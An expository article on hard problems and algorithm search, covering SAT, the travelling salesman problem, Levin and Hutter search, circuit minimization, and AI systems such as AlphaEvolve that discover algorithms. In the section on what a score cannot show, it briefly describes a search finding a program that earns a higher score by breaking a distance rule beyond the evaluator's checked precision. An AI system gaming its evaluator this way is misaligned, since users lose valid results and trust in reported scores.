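Random 3-SAT formulas have no special structure to exploit. When there are few clauses per variable, nearly every formula has many solutions and a solver soon finds one. When there are very many, the solver runs into contradictions early. The hardest formulas have close to 4.27 clauses per variable, the threshold at which random formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never. Solvers struggle to prove that a formula near this threshold has no solution if it has more than several hundred variables. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988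 that for any fixed ratio above this threshold, almost all random formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs of unsatisfiability.

### Proving that a tour is the shortest

The best exact method for large travelling salesman problems is branch and cut, which combines good tours with proofs that no tour can be much shorter. The proofs come from a relaxed problem that allows fractions of roads. Each road gets a value between 0 and 1, and the values at each city must add up to two because a tour enters and leaves every city once. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under such constraints, quickly finds the values that minimize the total length, with each road's length multiplied by its value. Every tour satisfies the constraints, so no tour can be shorter than this minimum.

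The first bound is often poor. Suppose six cities form two triangles with sides of 1 km, and the triangles are 10 km apart. The shortest solution uses the two triangles as separate round trips, for a total of 6 km. A real tour has to cross the gap and come back, so the program adds a constraint that the roads between the triangles must have a total value of at least two. The bound rises to 24 km. Such constraints are called cutting planes, because they cut off false solutions without excluding any tour.

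When new cuts no longer help much, the program branches by picking a road and creating two subproblems, one for tours that use the road and one for tours that don't. It can discard a subproblem once its lower bound reaches the length of the best tour found so far.

In March 2025 a team led by William Cook finished proving that a walking tour of 81,998 South Korean bars was the shortest possible. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives the walking time as 178 days and the number of possible tours as about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. Bellman's algorithm would be impractical beyond a few dozen stops.

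Finding the tour was the easy part. Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program LKH found one within 0.09% of the optimum about an hour after he received the data, and the optimal one a day later. The proof took about 44 years of processor time, spread over hundreds of cores. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares it with four earlier road-map problems:

| Stops | Solved | Subproblems | Processor time |
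|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

For the Korean tour, the team spent longer on cutting planes and compared 16 possible splits before each branching step. They didn't have the resources to repeat the experiment, so they don't know how much of the improvement was luck.

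The largest traveling salesman instance of any kind with a proved optimum is still a chip-making problem with 85,900 points, solved in 2005–06 (University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*). But size alone does not determine difficulty. University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a problem with only 33,708 cities as unsolved, although its best known tour is within about 0.03% of the lower bound, a gap too small to matter to a delivery company.

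### When only a small part of the problem is hard

Some NP-hard problems become easy when one number in the input, called a parameter, is small. Suppose a network has 1,000 dots joined by lines, and the question is whether 20 dots can be chosen so that every line has at least one chosen end. There are about 3 × 10^41 sets of 20 dots, but a program doesn't have to check them all. It can pick any line with no chosen end, try each of its two ends in turn, and repeat with the lines that remain. It stops after 20 choices, so it explores at most 2^20, or about a million, branches.

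The program can also shrink the network first. A dot with more than 20 lines must be in the set, because otherwise all its neighbours would have to be, and there are more than 20 of them. Once the program has chosen all such dots, each remaining dot can cover at most 20 lines, so if more than 400 lines are left, the answer is no. Better branching rules also reduce the running time. With the rules David Harris and N. S. Narayanaswamy published in 2024, the exponential part grows like 1.253^k for a set of k dots, and 1.253^20 is less than 100.

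An algorithm of this kind takes f(k) × n^c steps, with the same c for every k. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists for finding a clique of k dots. The method is also too slow when the parameter is large, because finding a cover of 200 dots could take 2^200 branches.

Another useful parameter is treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. A program can colour a network of small treewidth by moving through it piece by piece and storing only the possible colours of the few dots where the finished part meets the rest. With treewidth 6 and three colours, it stores at most 3^7, or 2,187, combinations at a time, however large the network is. Such networks occur in practice. Mikkel Thorup showed in 1998 that the network of possible jumps within a C program has treewidth at most 6 if the programmer avoids "goto" statements.

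### Why a little noise can help

Branch and cut solves many linear programs, usually with the simplex method. The constraints of a linear program define a many-sided solid, and the simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the solution until it can't be improved further. Linear programming is in P because other algorithms solve it in polynomial time, but the usual simplex rule can take exponential time. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty built slightly squashed cubes on which that rule visits every corner, about 10^15 of them in 50 dimensions. Yet the method had been fast on practical problems for decades.

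Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference in 2001 with smoothed analysis. They let an adversary choose the worst possible input and then added a little random noise to its numbers. The expected number of steps was polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise.

Their proof considers a version of the simplex method that follows the outline of the solid's two-dimensional shadow. The outline turns through 360° in total, so it can have an enormous number of corners only if nearly all the turns are tiny. If every turn were at least 1°, there could be at most 360 corners. Noise makes tiny turns unlikely. In 2025 Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts showed that the number of steps grows roughly like 1/√σ, so noise 100 times smaller means about ten times as many steps. They also showed that no version of the simplex method can make the number of steps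 grow substantially more slowly as the noise shrinks.

Real data contain measurement errors and other irregularities, so inputs as delicate as the squashed cubes rarely occur. The same idea applies to some NP-hard problems, such as the knapsack problem, which a program can solve by keeping only the packings that no other packing beats on both weight and value. If the items' weights and values are both 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the program must keep all 2^n packings of n items. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2003 that with random noise in the values, the expected number of packings it must keep is only polynomial in n.

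Noise can't explain everything, though. Beier and Vöcking later showed that, for a large class of optimization problems, noise makes a problem easy only if it was already easy for small whole numbers. Knapsack meets this condition, but the travelling salesman problem doesn't unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm. The success of branch and cut must therefore have other causes.

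### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem applies to methods that search for a good solution by testing candidates one at a time, never repeating one. All such methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the candidates.

Suppose four boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a method must find a 1. There are 16 ways to fill the boxes. Whichever box the method opens first, it will find a 1 there in eight of the 16 cases. It will find one in the second box in four more, because the contents of the first box give no information about the others. A method can do better than blind search only if some fillings are more likely than others and it opens the boxes in an order that suits the likely ones. For example, if the 1s tend to be on the left, a method that starts from the left will find one sooner on average.

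A heuristic therefore gains only by fitting the structure of its inputs. One program can still work on many kinds of input. The theorem averages over all possible tables of values, and nearly all of these are random lists with no pattern. Problems that people can write down in a few pages are a tiny and unusual fraction. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a SAT solver, because the solver reads the formula instead of just testing assignments. CDCL works on formulas from many different industries because they share some structure. How much more a program can gain in practice by fitting a narrower family is an open question.

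### Solvers written by AI systems

Green and colleagues tested this by giving a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, sample formulas from one family at a time and asking it to write a solver for that family from scratch. They did this for 189 families and kept about a fifth of the formulas in each for testing. For each family, they used a strong baseline, whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on the sample formulas.

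The specialists beat this baseline on 64% of the families. The score is the running time, with a penalty of twice the ten-minute limit for each unsolved formula. On average, the specialists' score was 12 times better, or five times better when Green and colleagues included the time to check the answers. Producing a solver took about an hour and a half and cost $37. Most of the gains came from recognizing the problem a formula encoded. One specialist detects formulas that require placing more rooks on a chessboard than its rows can hold, and refutes them by counting. The agents combined known algorithms from the literature and invented no new ones.

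One specialist also failed in the way the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. On a family of graph-colouring formulas, it scored 10,000 times worse than the baseline because the test set contained a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, which the agent had never seen. Without that formula, the specialist scored 14 times better than the baseline. Such failures waste time but need not produce wrong answers, because an independent program checks every solution and every proof that no solution exists. Writing a specialist is worthwhile only when there are enough formulas to solve. In simulations, it became the best choice for most families only above about 2,000 formulas.

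Other projects use AI to improve general solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents rewrite five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition over 70 rounds, using only results on that year's inputs as feedback. Their best solver solved 347 of the 2025 inputs, compared with 334 for that year's winner and 331 for the runner-up on the same machines. The developers of the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had also used language models to improve it, although Yu and colleagues call the winners human-designed. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* has since listed separate awards for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which cannot win the regular prizes.

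AI-written solvers have also caught up with established ones in satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which adds arithmetic and other theories to logical formulas. In March, *LLM2SMT* (2026) described an agent-written solver that came close to z3 and cvc5 on a single theory. By September, *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reported an AI-written solver for linear arithmetic that solved more problems than OpenSMT, the winner of that year's competition. The AI-written solver's developers could not rule out that the model had seen existing solvers' code in training.

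The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Sun and colleagues reported that AutoSAT, a system in which language models rewrite a solver's heuristics, beat the old solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas but beat the much stronger Kissat on only four. Simple tuning can also rival new code. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), changing Kissat's settings alone improved its score on one family of formulas from 2,230 to 487, where lower is better.

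For the travelling salesman problem, experts still write better programs than AI agents do from scratch. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems with 21,215 to 47,608 cities and allowed each program an hour per problem. Programs written from scratch did far worse than a leading human-designed solver. When the agents started from that solver's code, they improved it, but by no more than reducing the number of tours it keeps from 300 to 100 would. On a simpler scheduling problem, programs written from scratch beat the human-designed programs they were compared with. GPT-6 Astra, which Lv and colleagues tested only on improving existing code, might have done better from scratch than the other models did.

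### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A common idealized model treats the chain as a string of beads on a three-dimensional grid, where some beads repel water. The task is to find the fold that brings the most water-repelling beads next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that this task is NP-hard. A chain of 100 beads has roughly 10^67 possible folds.

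In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The NP-hardness proof covers every possible string of beads, including strings that encode difficult logical puzzles, but natural proteins are a small selection of the possible chains. A chain that took years to find its best shape would be useless to a cell, so evolution has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably.

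AlphaFold also uses information that the idealized problem leaves out. It was trained on well over 100,000 known structures, and it compares each protein with its relatives in other species. Positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives and for those with no fixed shape. Its success doesn't provide a method for solving the idealized problem, and AlphaFold doesn't prove that a predicted shape has the lowest possible energy.

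### Fortnow's Optiland

In his 2022 article, Fortnow argued that we were heading for a world he called Optiland, which has many of the benefits of P = NP but still has secure encryption. Solvers and machine learning were producing good schedules, translations and protein structures, while encryption remained secure because its designers can choose the hardest inputs. Machine learning had achieved more in chess and Go than P = NP alone would be expected to give, because perfect play requires analyzing a long alternation of moves, not just searching for one solution.

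At the time, Fortnow thought it would be a long time before an AI system could fill in the details of his informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 2026), he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI systems finding the proofs themselves within five years. He also predicted that the new galactic 3-SAT algorithm would never beat CDCL, and asked what people could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't do today by other means.

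One benefit of a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems is that people could rely on its results. A program could use it to settle which 33,708-city tour is shortest, or whether a random formula with thousands of variables has a solution. When a heuristic searches for a day and finds no solution, it often remains unclear whether one exists. In his article, Fortnow warns that machine learning may fail on inputs unlike its training data, and that NP-completeness still means there is "likely no algorithm that will always work and scale".

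Secure encryption, the other half of Optiland, is less certain than it was in 2022. Fortnow wrote that year that nobody expected machine learning to break cryptographic protocols, but AI systems have since helped find the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

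## Is finding the best algorithm itself a hard problem?

Finding a faster algorithm is itself a problem, with a description of a task as its input and a program as its output. For any task whose answers are easy to check, Levin's method of running all possible programs side by side takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program. But the constant is usually so large that the method is useless without modification, and some other tasks have no fastest program.

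### Running every program at once

To factor a number, for example, Levin's method starts every possible program on that number. Whenever a program stops, the method multiplies the factors that program printed to check them. Most programs run forever or print nonsense, which wastes time but does no other harm.

A computer can't run infinitely many programs at the same speed, so the method has to divide the time unevenly among them. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple schedule that gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on. The order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program 3 gets every eighth step, starting with the fourth, so if it needs 100 steps to find the factors, it finishes at step 796.

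Levin's own method divides the time among programs according to their length, giving a program p of |p| bits a share of 2^(−|p|). No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total of the shares at or below 1. One way to do this is to work in phases. In phase 25, the method restarts every program of fewer than 25 bits and allows a 15-bit program 2^10 steps and a 5-bit program 2^20. Each new phase doubles these allowances. If a 15-bit program needs 1,000 steps to find the factors, it succeeds in phase 25 at the latest. The first 25 phases take a total of at most 2^26 steps, or about 67,000 times as many as the program needs alone. In general, the method takes at most 4 × 2^|p| times as many steps as p, not counting the time for checking answers.

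This constant factor depends on the program but not on the number being factored, so it does not affect the asymptotic running time. But for a program of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, it is about 2^1000, or 10^301.

Discovering the right program removes this constant, because anyone who knows the program can run it directly. Partial knowledge also helps, because the argument works for any way of dividing up the time. If a searcher gives the right program a millionth of the time, the factor is about a million, however long the program is. People and AI systems that can tell promising ideas from hopeless ones are in effect changing the shares. The Claude model that found the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm wrote 14 million tokens, whereas there are more than 10^4000 ways to fill one page with 3,000 letters. Hutter notes that researchers have successfully used adapted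 versions of Levin's method on difficult machine-learning problems.

### Searching through proofs as well

Levin's method needs a quick way to check answers. It never stops on a formula with no satisfying assignment, because no output can pass the check. Hutter's variant instead relies on proofs about the programs. It starts from an exact definition of the task, such as a slow program that is known to be right, and does three things at once:

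- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible formal proofs. Whenever one shows that some program always gives the right answer within a certain number of steps, it adds that program and its time limit to a list.
- It spends another 10% working out what these time limits are for the input at hand.
- It spends 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. It stops after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, and each time it restarts with whichever program is then the best.

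If a listed program has a time limit of t steps, Hutter's method takes at most 5t, plus a multiple of the time needed to calculate t, plus a constant. Restarts can raise the number of steps to 4t, and these steps get 80% of the running time, which gives 4t/0.8, or 5t. The enormous factor in Levin's method appears only in the added terms here, and these matter less and less as inputs grow, provided that t is quick to calculate.

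Hutter's example was matrix multiplication. If an algorithm with a provable limit of about n² log n steps existed, his method would already match it to within a factor of five. The lower bound of November 2026 rules out such an algorithm for arithmetic circuits. But the 9/4 algorithm exists and has a proof, so Hutter's method, given a strong enough proof system, already achieved an exponent of 9/4 in 2002, when the best known exponent was 2.376. Nobody could have noticed, because the method has to go through about 2^L candidates before it reaches a proof of L bits. For a proof of 125 kilobytes, or a million bits, that is about 2^1,000,000 candidates.

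This method offers little benefit for a SAT solver that finishes in seconds on industrial formulas when nobody can prove that it will. The only sharp time limit for such a program is its actual running time, which takes as long to calculate as the program takes to run, so the method again multiplies the running time by more than 2^|p|. The method also has a logical gap, pointed out by Peter van Emde Boas. Its own proof system can't prove that the method is correct, because such a proof would establish the system's consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out.

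### What no program can decide about programs

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide in every case whether a candidate program does its job. His theorem covers every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Sorting lists correctly is one such property. Given any program A, we can write a program that runs A, ignores the result, and then sorts its input by merge sort. This program sorts correctly if and only if A stops, so a general test for sorting programs would solve the halting problem.

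Rice's theorem doesn't cover running time, but a similar argument does. Given a program A, let B be a program that, on an input of length n, runs A for n steps. If A is still running after that, B stops; otherwise, B counts to 2^n before stopping. B therefore runs in polynomial time exactly if A runs forever. If A searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops only when it finds one, then deciding whether B runs in polynomial time means settling Goldbach's conjecture.

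A search can avoid this difficulty by building a step limit into every candidate program. A program that stops itself after n³ steps runs in polynomial time, and every problem in P has a program with a limit of nᵏ steps for some k. Fortnow remarks that people usually know how a well-designed program works despite Rice's theorem.

For some problems, there is no best program. Manuel Blum showed in 1967 how to construct a problem where, for every program that solves it, another takes only the logarithm of the first one's time on all but finitely many inputs. The running times are towers of exponents. For inputs of one size, a program might take 2^65,536 steps, the next program 65,536 and the one after that 16. Each program removes one level from the tower, but the towers get taller as the input grows, so the sequence never ends.

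Blum's theorem is compatible with Hutter's. For one of Blum's problems, some program takes only the logarithm of the time that Hutter's method takes. If the proof system could prove that program correct, Hutter's method would eventually find it and take at most a constant factor longer, which contradicts the logarithmic gap. So the system cannot prove the faster program correct. Hutter adds that no program can compute Blum's sequence of ever faster programs.

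Blum's problems are artificial, but matrix multiplication has a much milder version of the same property. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1982 that for every scheme like Strassen's, which multiplies blocks of a fixed size, there is another with a lower exponent. The exponents of such schemes can get as close as one likes to a limit, called ω, whose value is unknown, but none reaches it.

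### Finding the smallest circuit

For circuits, the search is finite. The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is to decide, given the complete table of a function's values and a number s, whether a circuit with at most s gates computes the function. Murray and Williams (2017), in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*, call it the definitive problem of circuit synthesis and date its study to the 1950s.

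A small example is the majority function of three bits, which is 1 if at least two of them are 1. Its table, from 000 to 111, is 00010111. An obvious circuit checks each pair of bits and combines the results:

(x and y) or (x and z) or (y and z)

This takes five gates. A better circuit takes four, which is the minimum:

(x and y) or (z and (x or y))

Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical for larger functions. Donald Knuth worked out the minimum number of gates for every function of five bits, allowing any type of two-input gate. There are about 4 billion such functions, but 2^64 functions of six bits.

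MCSP is in NP, because a program can test a proposed circuit on every row of the table in time polynomial in the table's length. Nobody has proved that it is not in P, since that would also prove P ≠ NP. Nobody knows whether it is NP-complete, a question that Ilango's *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* traces to Levin's original work on NP-completeness. The problem does not appear in any title in Fortnow's October 2026 index of OpenAI's theory results.

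The evidence on whether MCSP is NP-complete is mixed. Two close relatives of MCSP are NP-hard, one for functions with several output bits and one for tables with blanks. Ilango showed that satisfiability reduces to a version of MCSP in which circuits may also use a black box with random answers, and considered this the strongest evidence yet that MCSP is NP-complete. However, Allender and Hirahara proved in *New Insights on the (Non)-Hardness of Circuit Minimization and Related Problems* that, if one-way functions exist, the problem of estimating the minimum size very roughly is neither in P nor NP-complete. Roughly, the estimate may be wrong by a factor almost as large as the length of the table.

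Some results on related problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which AI systems refuted in October 2026. One example is *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (July 2026), which is about circuits without "not" gates. Bounds like these may still hold, but they now need proofs that don't assume ETH.

The best reason to think MCSP is hard comes from cryptography. By Claude Shannon's counting argument, nearly every function of 20 bits needs on the order of 2^20/20, or about 52,000, gates. The functions that ciphers use need far fewer, yet their truth tables are supposed to look random. A fast algorithm for MCSP would distinguish these tables from random ones, so, as Murray and Williams note, no such functions would be secure. It would also be exactly the kind of test that the natural proofs barrier is about.

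### Short programs and secure encryption

A related problem concerns programs instead of circuits. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. A very short program can print a million zeros, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself. The output of a cipher with a 256-bit key may look as random as the coin tosses, but a short program containing the key can print it.

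Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is slightly hard to compute on typical strings. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) states the condition precisely: for some polynomial p, every efficient randomized program must compute K^t incorrectly with probability at least 1/p(n) on random n-bit strings, for all large n. The time limit t can be any polynomial at least (1 + ε)n for some constant ε > 0.

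One direction of the proof uses a function that takes a program and its length, runs the program for t steps, and returns the length and the output. This function is easy to compute. Reversing it means finding a program of a given length that prints a given string, so trying lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on finds the shortest such program. If there were no one-way functions, an efficient program could reverse this function on nearly all random strings, and K^t would be easy to compute for those strings.

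For the other direction, a one-way function can be used to stretch a short random key into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Such strings have short programs and coin tosses don't, so a reliable way to compute K^t would distinguish the two. A program that is right on nearly all strings might still fail on these few, so Liu and Pass had to construct a generator whose outputs are common enough to prevent that. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) reports that Ilango, Ren and Santhanam later extended the equivalence from uniformly random strings to any distribution that a program can sample efficiently.

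The same idea also limits the search for programs. *The program is still there* (2026) describes target strings of N bits that each have a fast program of about √N bits. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time search has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For N = 1,000,000, those lengths are about 1,000 and 500,000 bits. If P = NP, by contrast, a search could build a shortest fast program one bit at a time, checking at each step whether the bits so far can still be completed.

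*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, an October survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), lists as open whether a fast algorithm for K^t would also solve NP-complete problems. It also discusses a measure of Levin's that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a 100-bit program that takes 2^20 steps scores 120. Levin's search takes roughly 2^120 steps to find such a program. Nobody has proved that computing the lowest score of any program that outputs a given string takes more than polynomial time, even though such a proof would not have to settle P versus NP.

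### What limits the system that searches

An AI system that searches for algorithms has computational limits of its own. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. A longer text adds work within each layer, which can be done in parallel across positions, but it doesn't add layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute anything one such pass can, if the network's numbers have on the order of log n bits for a text of n tokens. These circuits consist of threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough.

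Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input lists n swaps of two cups. Most theorists believe that no circuits of this type can work out where the ball ends up for every n, although suitable circuits exist for four cups. If the theorists are right, a single pass of a fixed transformer would fail on long enough lists. This limit is also unproved. According to Goldberg and colleagues, researchers were still trying to show that even one explicitly described function needs more than polynomially many gates in threshold circuits with only two layers.

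Written reasoning removes the restriction. If the transformer writes down the ball's position after each swap, each pass has to follow only one swap. Each token it writes adds another pass through the layers, so the total depth of the calculation grows with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that with polynomially many tokens of reasoning, transformers can solve every problem in P.

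Neither result limits the programs that a transformer can write. A loop of a few lines can follow a million swaps, and its text is the same however long the list is. A circuit that only prints a fixed text is about as simple as a circuit can be, so the network's depth does not prevent it from writing any single program. Whether a trained system will find a particular program depends on its training and how it searches.

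### From undecidable to impossible?

Rice's and Blum's theorems rule out a method that works for every program or every problem, but AI systems don't need such a method to find good algorithms. An AI system can ignore programs it can't analyze. It can also produce a proof along with each program, and software such as Lean can check that proof even though no software can judge all programs. If successes are easy to recognize, the search is worthwhile even when most attempts fail.

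A useful algorithm doesn't have to be the best. Strassen's exponent of 2.81 for matrix multiplication was a big improvement on 3, although later algorithms have lowered it to about 2.37. Many discovered algorithms are also useful for only a few input sizes, where the undecidability disappears. Suppose a candidate method for sorting ten items is a fixed list of pairs of positions to compare and, if necessary, swap. By a well-known theorem, such a method sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. There are only 1,024 such lists of ten items, so a computer can check a candidate almost instantly.

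Even optimality can be proved in a particular case. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalls his October view of the new bound of 2.25. He would have started to think it was optimal if it had stood for a while, perhaps 35 days, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it optimal, as OpenAI did in November.

The result about one-way functions gives a better reason for doubt than undecidability does. It covers cases in which a short, fast program exists and is easy to check, yet no efficient search can find it. But the program in those cases is generated from a random key, much as in encryption. Nobody has shown that fast algorithms for problems such as matrix multiplication or 3SUM are hidden in this way, and the ones that AI systems found in October 2026 evidently were not hidden.

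## How do AI systems search for algorithms, and what have they found?

AI systems have found new algorithms in two main ways. Some write thousands of candidate programs, run them and keep those that score best. This method has mostly produced small efficiency gains in code that people already use. Others work out an algorithm by reasoning and prove that it is correct and fast. Algorithms found this way have beaten records that had stood for decades, though often only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

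### Propose and test

The best-known system that proposes programs and tests them is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), its users describe the problem in ordinary language and provide a first program, typically a naive one. They also supply an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the loop that follows:

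1. The system takes programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The system compiles each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. Correct programs with top scores go into the database, and the loop starts again.

If every new program came from the current best one, the search could get stuck on a single idea. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps several separate populations, or the best program of each length or complexity, so that a weaker program with a different approach has time to improve.

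Google DeepMind had built three earlier systems that also proposed candidates and scored them automatically.

| System | What it varies | Task | New result | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | lists of products | multiplying 4 × 4 matrices when 1 + 1 = 0 | 47 multiplications | 49 |
| AlphaDev (2023) | processor instructions | sorting three numbers | 17 instructions | 18 |
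| FunSearch (2023) | short functions | placing points in eight dimensions with no three in line | 512 points | 496 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | whole programs | multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications | 49 |

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev used neural networks that learned by trial and error, as if playing a game in which shorter solutions score higher. AlphaDev made a small but useful improvement to sorting. It removed an instruction that copied a value from the routine for sorting three numbers, which still uses three comparisons, the minimum possible. Its routines made a widely used sorting library up to 70% faster on lists of five items, but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

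FunSearch was the first of these systems to have a language model write the candidates. In the points problem, the model wrote a short function that ranked the possible points, and a fixed program went through them in that order, adding each point that broke no rule.

AlphaEvolve found the 48 products for 4 × 4 matrices indirectly, by improving an optimizer that adjusts the numbers in the products until they give nearly the right answer and then rounds them. Checking the result exactly is simple, because a scheme is correct if 4,096 coefficients have the right values. Strassen's seven-product method, applied twice, needs 49 multiplications. Applied five times, the new scheme needs about 255 million multiplications for two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, about 10% fewer than the 282 million in Strassen's method. Abraham Waksman published a method with only 46 multiplications in 1970, but it swaps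 the order of factors, so it does not work when the entries are themselves matrices.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's uses in working systems, including data centre scheduling, matrix multiplication code and circuit design. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, which is a few lines long, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix routine used to train the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. It sped up another routine, used to run such models, by up to 32.5%.

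### What a score cannot show

None of these gains changes how fast a running time grows with input size. An evaluator can run a program on only finitely many inputs, so a high score does not guarantee good performance on larger ones. A program might take n² steps up to n = 10,000 and 2^n steps after that. Even when the growth rate is the same at every size, timing cannot detect a small difference in the exponent. On a million items, n² and n^1.9992 differ by about 1%, and two runs of the same program can differ by more than that.

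The method would also have discarded the most important algorithms of October 2026, the new ones for 3SUM and 3-SAT. They are slower than simple algorithms at every input size a computer can handle, so an evaluator that measures speed would rank them near the bottom.

A search of this type can still lead to an asymptotic bound if a theorem extends its result from one size to all sizes. Strassen's recursion turns the 48-product scheme into an algorithm for matrices of any size, with an exponent of log 48 / log 4, or about 2.79. The best known exponent in 2025 was already lower, at 2.37.

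Search can help with hardness proofs in the same way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions new limits on approximating the metric travelling salesman problem that researchers obtained with AlphaEvolve. The system found a small building block for a reduction, and people proved that the reduction works at every size. It shows that beating a ratio of 111/110, or about 1.0091, is NP-hard, which is slightly stronger than the previous record of 117/116 and the older bound of 123/122.

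The evaluator also has to measure what the user wants. If it checks distances to only six decimal places, the search may find a program that scores higher by breaking a distance rule at the seventh. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts who worked with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. The search loop is easier to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

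### A spanning tree in linear time

Unlike a score, a proof can cover every input size. In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for an algorithm that researchers had sought for decades.

Suppose a network has n dots and m lines, and each line has a weight, such as a length or a price. The problem is to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of lines with the lowest total weight that connects all the dots. Joseph Kruskal's 1956 method sorts the lines from lightest to heaviest and adds each one unless its two ends are already connected. Sorting takes on the order of m log m steps. Just reading the input takes about m steps, so the goal was a running time of at most a constant times m.

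In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan reached that goal with an algorithm that uses coin tosses. The heaviest line on any loop is unnecessary, because the rest of the loop still connects its ends. The algorithm picks about half the lines at random, finds the lightest tree or trees among them, and uses these to discard heavy lines from the whole network. On average, at most about 2n lines remain. Removing the coin tosses was difficult because, on some networks, a fixed rule for choosing the half could pick the wrong lines every time.

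The best deterministic algorithm with a known running time was Bernard Chazelle's. *A minimum spanning tree algorithm with inverse-ackermann type complexity* (2000) gives its running time as O(m α(m, n)). The function α grows without limit, but it is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist, as Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* The gap between this running time and linear time therefore mattered only in theory. Checking whether a given tree is the cheapest was already possible in linear time, according to *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs*.

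*An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm* (Pettie and Ramachandran, 1999) presented a deterministic algorithm that is provably within a constant factor of the fastest possible, although its exact running time was unknown. Its running time is proportional to the smallest number of weight comparisons that any method needs. The algorithm breaks the network into tiny pieces and finds the best sequence of comparisons for each kind of piece by exhaustive search. To show that it runs in linear time, it was enough to prove that some method uses at most a constant times the number of edges in comparisons, however long its other steps take.

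On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song proved in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* that a deterministic algorithm can find a minimum spanning tree in linear time. Their result implies that the 1999 algorithm already ran in linear time.

### How the proof discards lines

In *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Zadeh (2026) adapts the proof's main tool, a way to show that a line is unnecessary without looking at the whole network. For each dot, the algorithm lists the lowest-weight lines to a limited number of neighbours. It then chooses a small set of dots, called portals, so that every full list contains at least one portal.

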